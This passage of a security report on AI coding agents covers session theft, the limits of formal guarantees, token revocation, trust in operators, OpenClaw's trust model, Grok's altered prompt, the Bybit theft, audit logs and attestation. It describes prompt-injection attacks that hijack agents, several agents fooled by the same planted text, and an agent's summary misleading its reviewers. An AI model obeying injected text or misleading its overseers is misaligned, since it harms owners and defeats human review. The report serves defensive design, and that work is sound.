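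Nous did much worse on the prompt-injection test AgentDojo, where it caught 4 of 27 attacks and none of the three that Zhang and Jiang classed as credential leaks. An ordinary language model asked only whether each action might be harmful caught 16. Many of Nous's rules covered commands and file access, while AgentDojo's attacks used tools for sending money or email.

The AgentDojo result, though small, is probably a better guide than the results from the researchers' own benchmark. They built that benchmark after tuning the system, and one of them labelled every case. They describe its results as diagnostic rather than as independent validation.

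Neither test covers a thief using the owner's session. In half of the 60 hijackings, only the verifier caught the attack, by finding traces such as planted instructions in files. A thief who types a request into the owner's account leaves no planted instruction.

Zhang and Jiang also want safety checks to compare the agent's action with what its user asked for. This could catch an agent that pays a stranger when its user asked it to pay the rent. It wouldn't catch a thief using the owner's credentials, because the agent would be doing what the thief asked.

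The proposal to profile each owner's normal behaviour seems more promising. If the developer usually asks for one or two repositories, a sudden request for 49 would stand out. The system would need a history to compare against, and a careful thief could still avoid notice by asking for one repository a day.

### Guarantees that assume an honest owner

Parkinson and colleagues assume that owners are benign but may make mistakes. Their analysis also excludes a compromised identity provider (the service that confirms who is signing in) and misuse by the people who set an agent's limits and prices.

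This matters for their limit on how much extra access an agent can hold, because the limit rises with any extra budget the owner approves. In their simulated attack, the issuer asked the owner about an agent's request for 22 private repositories. An attentive owner would refuse. A thief in the owner's session could approve, and the issuer would then add enough budget for the agent to read all 22 for an hour. Each repository has a weight of 1 and the session's multiplier is 3, so the extra budget is at least

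`Δ = 22 × 60 × 1 × 3 = 3,960 units`

The limit for that hour is at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units without approval, but it could be 4,860 or more with approval. The theorem still holds, but it no longer protects the developer's code.

The ceiling, which forbids combinations such as reading private code and publishing it, may still limit what a thief can do. In Parkinson and colleagues' design, an organisation's security team sets the ceiling, so a thief who impersonates an agent's owner can't remove it. A developer who works alone sets both the ceiling and the agent's other limits, so a thief with the developer's login could change both.

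Other systems have the same gap. Muruaga proved that no agent's blast radius exceeds that of the person who started the chain, but a thief who impersonates that person has the same blast radius. Progent's solver detects when a policy becomes wider but leaves the decision to the user, so a thief posing as the user could approve the change. PAuth accepts only payments that match a task the user has signed, but a thief who can sign as the user can write and sign a different task.

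In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) list similar exceptions for a payment system designed by their company, ChainIT. The system can't stop a fraudster who deceives an authorised person, or approvers who work together to steal. It also can't rule out a break-in at the company that issues the credentials, or the misuse of an agent's machine while that machine can still use its key.

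These guarantees stop an agent from exceeding its owner's authority. A thief who already has that authority doesn't have to break any of them.

### Protecting the owner's authority

Passkeys and hardware security keys make it much harder to steal a login with a fake website. The device signs a message that works only for the real site's address, so the fake site gets nothing it can reuse. Blackburn and colleagues want this kind of strong authentication for irreversible payments, and say that text messages alone usually don't provide it.

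A strong login doesn't protect the session that follows. A website can tie the session to a key that never leaves the developer's computer, so a copied session token won't work on another computer. Malware on the developer's computer can still use the session. At Binance, the attackers were working from the engineers' computers, so a stronger login alone might not have kept them out.

The developer can limit what a stolen session grants by keeping a second account for policy changes. The developer would use the everyday account to instruct the agent and approve its access to, say, five related repositories. Only the policy account could add more repositories, turn off branch protection or authorise another service. A thief with the everyday session could then misuse those five repositories, but not the other 45.

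This is probably the most useful change for the developer, because the limit holds even after the thief has signed in. To set it up, the developer would have to move their repositories into an organisation that the policy account owns, because a personal GitHub account has full control over its own repositories. The developer should also use the policy account rarely, preferably from another computer, and make sure the everyday account can't reset its password.

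Requiring the developer to confirm each policy change on a phone can add another check. Each confirmation should cover one exact change. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, each approval applies to a digest, a short code computed from all the details of a payment. In one example, two people must approve a $60,000 transfer. If someone changes the recipient's account after the first approval, the digest changes and that approval no longer counts. Approving an unusual payment also doesn't expand what the agent may do next time.

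The developer's phone could similarly ask them to confirm write access to the website for one agent until 15:00. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building such messages from the issuer's own records, because an attacker may control the agent's explanation of why it needs access. The stolen session must also not be able to register a new phone, or the thief could use that phone to confirm the change. This check still depends on the developer reading the message, and most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. Approval by a second person would also help, but this developer works alone.

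A delay gives the owner time to notice a change they didn't make. For example, the developer could let reductions in access take effect immediately but make increases wait 24 hours, with a notice sent to the owner's phone. Shortening the delay or changing where notices go has to wait just as long, since a thief would otherwise do that first.

Delays can also hold up legitimate work. If the build fix turned out to need the shared library, the agent might have to wait until the next day. The developer could avoid most of these waits by delaying only changes to the overall limits, not temporary access within them. A delay also helps only if somebody reads the notice. The attackers at Binance waited nine days after reaching Engineer A's computer before using the deployment token, so a 24-hour wait alone would be unlikely to discourage them.

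Short lifetimes work well for an agent's tokens, because a copied token soon stops working. Blackburn and colleagues give each payment a single-use credential that expires within seconds to minutes. But a thief with the owner's session can request another token whenever the last one expires. To stop this, the owner's session also has to be short, or the service has to require a fresh login before it grants more access.

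### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

If the developer suspects a theft, stopping the agent and revoking its tokens are separate steps. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Suppose the agent receives a one-hour GitHub token at 12:00. At 12:09 it pushes a branch, which starts a build, and at 12:10 the developer notices something wrong.

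If the developer stops the agent without revoking the token, a thief who has copied the token can use it for another 50 minutes. The build continues on GitHub's servers under its own credentials. A thief who has the developer's session can also start the agent again.

If the developer revokes the token but leaves the agent running, GitHub will soon reject the agent's requests. The agent can still send code it has already read to any permitted destination, and use any other credentials it holds. The harness may also be set up to fetch a new GitHub token automatically. A credential broker can stop issuing tokens, but it can't always cancel those that other services have already accepted.

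For a copied token, the time left after the developer stops the agent is

`W = min(E, R + ε) − S`

S is when the agent stops, R is when the developer revokes the token, E is when the token expires, and ε is how long the servers take to act on the revocation. If the developer stops the agent at 12:10 and revokes the token at 12:25, and the servers take two minutes to act, then W is 17 minutes. That may be long enough to copy every repository the token covers. Parkinson and colleagues note that a working version of their system would need to measure ε.

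If the developer revokes the token first, the other window lasts until the agent finishes or someone stops it. The token's expiry time doesn't shorten it. Any build or other program the agent started may continue even longer.

If someone steals the owner's session, the developer should use a clean computer to end all open sessions and replace the login, then block new tokens, stop the agents and revoke their existing tokens. If an agent is deleting data, the developer should stop it first. The developer also has to look for anything the thief left behind, such as a new access key, a connected app, a broader access policy or an instruction in an agent's memory.

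OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority so that other useful work can continue. This makes sense when one agent misbehaves, but it is riskier after an owner's session is stolen, because the developer may not know what else the thief has authorised.

Radar Digital reports that Binance suspended withdrawals after noticing the theft from its wallets, but the attackers kept moving money. They had used a feature of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum to delegate control of accounts to their own programs, which didn't need Binance's normal withdrawal system. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, almost four hours after the first, and Binance finished revoking the delegation on one wallet at 00:10.

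Binance had to develop a procedure for these revocations during the attack. Its wallets split the power to sign transactions, so no single key could cancel the delegations immediately. Splitting that power makes theft from a single place harder, but here it also slowed the response. OpenAI advises companies to practise responding to incidents before giving agents broad autonomy, which could reveal such delays.

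The response also can't begin until somebody reports a problem. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that an employee who runs a fake recruiter's code on a work laptop has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He had no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports running such code.

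## Trust in a single operator

An agent's limits can fail even if nothing is stolen, because the operator can change them. At a hosted coding service, any employee who can change the live system can change those limits.

### What an operator can change

Suppose the developer uses a hosted service to fix the failing build, and its agent holds a token for that one repository. An employee with full access to the service could do any of the following:

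- Change the agent's instructions. One extra line in the system prompt, the standing text that the harness sends to the model with every request, could tell the agent to install a particular library. The developer may have no way to see that text.
- Loosen its permissions. The employee could turn off the approval step, allow new network destinations or use the stored token directly.
- Edit or delete the logs, so that the developer sees an ordinary build fix.
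- Replace the software with a version that sends a copy of the code elsewhere.

Tool policies, sandboxes and credential brokers don't prevent any of this when they run on the operator's machines. GitHub, which the operator doesn't control, still limits the employee to the repositories the developer authorised the service to use.

Relying on a single operator can fail even when the operator is honest. An employee granting an agent access may select all repositories instead of one. A criminal may threaten the employee, or a court may order the company to hand over data. The company may also close, or a lone operator may fall ill, leaving agents running with nobody able to correct or stop them. Requiring a second person's approval helps against error, coercion and malice, but it makes absence a bigger problem because two people must be available.

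### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source agent platform that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Its central program, the gateway, checks who is connecting, stores the settings and sends the agent's commands to the computers that run them.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* draws one trust boundary around each gateway, which should serve either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. This has several consequences:

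- Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority behind those tools. If a colleague can message the developer's agent, the colleague can have it push code to any repository its token covers.
- Anyone who can edit the gateway's settings counts as a trusted operator.
- By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read and search every other agent's conversations on the gateway, including those with other users.
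- Commands on the gateway's computer and on paired devices run without approval prompts by default.

OpenClaw calls the missing prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The project designed the default for one trusted operator and considers shared authority fine among teammates who already trust each other. It also argues that most failures happen because somebody messages the agent and the agent does what they ask, not because of clever exploits. Operators should therefore decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model.

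OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* says that approval prompts reduce accidents but can't separate one user from another. An approved command can still change any file the computer's permissions allow, and the approval system can't follow everything a script loads.

Much of this is reasonable for one person with a spare computer, since asking operators to approve their own requests does not restrain them. But an approval prompt can stop a hijacked agent, so leaving prompts off by default seems inconsistent with the project's own advice to limit what a manipulated model can do. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. With prompts off and no sandbox, an injected command may not need to bypass any of these, so a report of it could be closed.

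OpenClaw's default settings tightly restrict who can reach the agent but place few limits on what it can then do, so it seems fair to call them either conservative or permissive. OpenClaw's *Security* calls them conservative. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from its own computer, and most chat channels answer a stranger's direct message with a pairing code. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's government, calls the settings permissive and notes that an agent outside a sandbox can open any file that the person who installed it can open.

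An operator can tighten these settings. The "cautious" preset asks before running any command that isn't on a list, and by default OpenClaw refuses the command if nobody is there to answer. IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be useful, but wants people to accept that risk deliberately, not through settings they overlooked.

### Criticism from 470 security advisories

The trust model assumes that the boundary around the gateway keeps strangers out. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 advisories, or notices of security flaws, filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway's connections accounted for 121 of them and the links to chat platforms for 119, together just over half. Another 77 concerned the rules about which commands may run.

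Their main criticism is of OpenClaw's structure, in which each part decided for itself whom to trust whenever another part called it. No single check covered a whole request. For example, the code for each of 15 chat platforms identified senders in its own way. Thirteen advisories describe code that relied on a display name or username, which a stranger could change to match a trusted person's. Suwansathit and colleagues think one shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen flaws.

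Flaws could also combine. Three flaws, each rated moderate or high in its advisory, together let an attacker run code on the host without logging in. Fixing one part at a time tends to miss such paths. The researchers recommend a single policy boundary that checks who started a request and whether that party may run the command with the given inputs.

The count of 470 advisories is a poor measure of how OpenClaw compares with other products. OpenClaw is popular, its code is public, and many researchers were looking for flaws at once, whereas a closed service may publish no such list. An advisory also doesn't show that anybody used the flaw, and maintainers have fixed many of the flaws. The structural argument doesn't depend on the count, and it matters even to someone who fully accepts OpenClaw's trust model, because the flaws let outsiders in.

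A unified boundary still wouldn't restrain the operator, who could change the boundary's policy. OpenClaw lets a team give its members different roles, but OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* explains that these roles organise work among people who already trust each other. Its *Operator scopes* likewise describes limits on each connection as guardrails, not as protection from hostile users.

Past flaws support that caution. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let an operator with ordinary write access change who could message the agent, a setting reserved for administrators. OpenClaw fixed it in March 2026. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes another that let a manipulated model change the gateway's saved settings. This second flaw broke a boundary that OpenClaw does promise to enforce, since its security model treats the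 agent's model as untrusted.

### Separate gateways

OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other. Its *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental tool that gives each customer a complete gateway in its own container, with separate storage and credentials. If one customer's agent goes wrong, the other customers should be unaffected.

Every customer still has to trust whoever runs the host. An administrator of the host can read customers' data and tokens, replace the software, or enter a container. OpenClaw lists resistance to a compromised host as a "non-goal". Customers who don't trust the same administrator need separate machines with separate administrators.

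The developer could run one gateway for the live website and another for the other 49 repositories. If the two gateways used different tokens and different accounts on the computer, a mistake in one gateway's settings would affect fewer repositories, but the same person would still control both.

### Hosted agents

When the developer uses a hosted service, some of the operator's powers move to the provider. OpenAI distinguishes three arrangements, which apply to the developer roughly like this:

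| Arrangement | What the developer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the agent and uses a commercial model | The harness, the host, the credentials and the permissions | The model, and the data that the developer sends to it |
| The provider runs the agent | Who may use it, which repositories it can reach and which actions need approval | The harness, the host, any stored credentials and the separation between customers |
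| Hybrid | The computer or connector that carries out some of the actions | The model, and often the harness that coordinates the work |

In the hybrid arrangement, the customer is responsible for any connector it manages, even when the provider's agent starts the request. This is extra work, but it lets the customer refuse requests at the connector. If the connector accepts pushes to only one repository, an employee at the provider can't change that by editing the agent's instructions.

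A customer usually can't check some controls that the provider is responsible for, such as how well it separates its customers and who can read the stored tokens. OpenAI advises companies to find out what evidence the provider can supply, and to ask outside vendors for their threat models and past security audits. For each important action, the records should connect the person who started the task to the agent, the action and its result.

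An audit is useful, but it describes the system the auditors saw, and an employee could change it the next day. The developer can get some independent evidence from GitHub, which keeps its own history of pushes and comments. If a push appears there but not in the service's log, something is wrong. This comparison won't reveal a leak of code that the agent had permission to read, because the copying would happen on the provider's machines.

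### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

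xAI didn't name the person or say how many people took part. It promised extra checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, which implies that at least one employee previously could. Grok's own replies blamed a "rogue employee", but these aren't evidence, since a model has no independent knowledge of who edited its prompt.

The Decoder reports that xAI blamed an earlier change, in February, on a former OpenAI employee. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes a deleted post by Igor Babuschkin of xAI, apparently about the February change, which says an employee thought the edit would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". If that is accurate, the change was closer to error than to malice, though users would have seen the same altered replies either way.

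The May change affected what a chatbot wrote. A similar edit to a coding agent's instructions could affect every repository its customers had let it change. Their tokens' existing permissions would be enough, and nobody would have to break into an account.

xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders notice a bad instruction, but only if the published text matches the text in use. When Grok later produced antisemitic replies, xAI blamed them partly on a line in the prompt. Willison found that this line didn't appear in the published history, and recommended that the system publish each new prompt automatically, since the manual process had clearly failed.

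The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI and Anthropic released system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their frontier systems. Anthropic's prompts didn't cover its developer interface and left out the descriptions of the model's tools, which matter a great deal for an agent.

### Approval by more than one person

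Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that no single person or credential can complete it. Under a two-person rule for a hosted service, one employee could propose a change to the agent's instructions, but it would take effect only after another employee approved it. Software has to enforce the rule, and no administrator should be able to switch it off alone. xAI had a review process, but someone could change the live prompt without going through it.

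A two-of-three rule lets any two of three approvers act together, so the work can continue when one is away. Suppose that each approver has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, whether through a stolen key, a threat or a bribe, and that these events are independent. If p is 0.02, the chance that at least two are compromised is

`3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.001176 + 0.000008 = 0.001184`

This is about 0.12%, or 17 times lower than the 2% for a single approver.

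Independence is a strong assumption. The three may use the same brand of laptop, report to the same manager or read requests on the same website. If there is also a 1% chance of something that compromises all of them at once, the total becomes

`0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001184 = 0.0112`

The rule now fails about 1.1% of the time, and the shared cause accounts for roughly nine-tenths of that. Halving each person's own risk to 1% would lower the total only to 1.03%, while halving the shared risk would lower it to 0.62%.

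The rule also affects how often the approvers can act. The last column below assumes that each approver is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Compromised, no shared cause | Compromised, with a 1% shared cause | Unable to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 2% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 1.0% | 27.1% |

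When a shared cause can make several approvers fail together, requiring all three to approve is barely better than requiring two, and it blocks legitimate work far more often. Letting any one of the three approve is worse than having a single approver, because an attacker can choose the weakest.

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) found the same effect with AI agents in place of people. Attacks succeeded 24% of the time against one agent and 86% of the time against seven agents, any of which could trigger an action. The rate for seven independent agents would be almost the same, at 85%. If four of the seven had to agree, attacks on independent agents would succeed about 6% of the time, but agents that read the same planted text will probably make the same mistake. A company that replaces its human approvers with several copies of one model may therefore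 get much less protection than the 6% figure suggests.

Threshold signatures enforce this kind of rule with cryptography. For example, three devices can each hold a share of one signing key, and any two of them can jointly produce a valid signature. With a suitable set-up, the whole key never exists in one place, so an administrator can't copy it from a server. The people who hold the shares still have to be independent, and everyone has to trust the set-up and the process for replacing a lost share.

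GitHub expects an ordinary login or token, not a threshold signature, before it changes a repository's settings. The developer would need another program to hold a GitHub credential and use it only after checking the signature. Whoever runs that program could use the credential without a valid signature.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though each transfer from the affected wallet needed at least three people to sign. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group. The signers managed the wallet through Safe{Wallet}, a website provided by another company.

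*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how the attackers got three valid approvals without stealing a signer's key. They compromised the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and used it to alter the website's code. The altered code worked normally for other customers, but when Bybit's signers went to approve what looked like a routine transfer, it substituted a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet, which they then emptied.

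The website corresponds to the shared cause in the calculation. Adding a fourth or fifth signer would have done little if all the signers had used the same page. Threshold signatures wouldn't have helped either, because the problem was what people signed, not where their keys were.

The signers had one more chance to notice, because each approved the transaction through a separate hardware wallet, a small device that keeps the key away from the computer. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved it without verifying the full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues are more sympathetic, because the important part of the request was a string of code that people can't easily read, and Bybit had previously approved a similar, legitimate transaction. They think such blind signing is likely enough that designers should plan for it.

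They suggest a simpler wallet that could only make ordinary transfers, so that a device could show each one in plain language. They also think a separate service with fixed rules about permitted transactions might have stopped the theft. Such a service would be more useful than another signer because it wouldn't depend on the website's display. Its rules would need protection from the same attackers, and Bybit would have to trust whoever could edit the rules.

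The same weakness can appear when people approve an agent's work. If two reviewers read only the agent's summary of its code, the agent can mislead both. One of them should look at the actual change on GitHub, preferably from a computer that the agent can't reach.

### Logs that the operator can't edit

Two-person approval prevents some harmful changes, and an independent log helps people discover others afterwards. IMDA recommends that a separate system the agent can't modify should control the agent's logs, network limits and stop switch. This protects the logs from the agent, but they are protected from the operator only if someone else runs the system that stores them.

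The usual method is to send each record immediately to an account where the operator can add entries but can't change or delete them. A hash chain makes later editing easier to detect. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every link that follows. An operator who holds the whole chain could recompute it from the altered entry onwards, so someone else needs to keep a copy of a recent code for comparison.

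Neither method ensures that the entries are true. An operator can leave out an event or record a false one from the start if the logging program runs on the operator's machine. The customer also has to trust whoever stores the log, and somebody has to read it.

### Attestation of the running software

A provider may publish safe software and run something else, but hardware attestation lets a developer check which program is running. When a program starts in a protected part of the processor, the hardware computes a hash, a short code that changes if the program changes. The processor signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. The developer's computer compares the signed hash with the hash of the published version, and sends the GitHub token only if they match. The token should go directly to the protected program over an encrypted connection, or the provider could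 intercept it.

Pinning a version is a weaker safeguard. OpenClaw lets the host's operator specify the exact software image for a gateway by its hash. This prevents unexpected updates, but the operator can change the hash at any time, and a remote customer gets no proof of which image is running.

Attestation still requires trust in the chip and its manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected processors. Someone also has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the published hash. A matching hash identifies the program that is running but does not rule out a serious flaw in it.

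The measurement also has to cover the right things. If the harness loads its system prompt from a database, an employee can change the prompt without changing the harness's hash. An attested version of Grok would have passed the check on 14 May unless the measurement included the prompt. If the harness sends requests to a model on another company's servers, the check doesn't verify that model.

### What a lone developer can afford

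For a developer who is both owner and operator, malice is hardly a concern, but error, coercion and absence still are. If a friend had to approve all 200 changes a month from the earlier example, at ten minutes each, it would take about 33 hours of the friend's time. Approving only the four policy changes a month, such as adding a repository or turning off branch protection, would take 40 minutes. The friend might answer only in the evening, so a change requested in the morning could wait all day.

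The developer could keep the password to the policy account and give the friend the hardware key that it requires at login, so that signing in takes both of them. Recovery codes need the same care, because anyone with the password and a code can sign in without the friend. The developer also has to sign out afterwards, or one person can make changes through the open session. If the repositories belong to a GitHub organisation, making the friend a second owner would increase the risk, because either owner can change the settings alone. With a 2% risk for each, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 4%.

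The friend may not understand the change and may approve whatever the developer asks. Requiring the friend's approval would still help against a thief who has the password, if the friend phones the developer before approving. It would help less against the developer's own mistakes, which a 24-hour delay before wider access takes effect might catch with less effort.

An outside log is probably worth setting up, since the developer only has to do it once and needs nobody's help to use it. IMDA notes that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears when it restarts, so even moving them somewhere permanent is an improvement. Attestation adds little on the developer's own laptop. It would be more useful with a hosted service, if the provider offers it, but choosing a one-repository token takes a few minutes and limits the provider's access no matter what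 software it runs.

A developer who runs agents alone needs a separate arrangement for periods of absence. The developer could give a friend the power to shut down the server that runs the agents, but no power to give the agents more access or do anything else. The friend could then do no worse than interrupt the work. The developer can also set every agent's access to lapse after 30 days unless it is renewed. Renewal takes a few minutes a month, and if the developer is in hospital, the agents lose their access even if nobody remembers that they exist.
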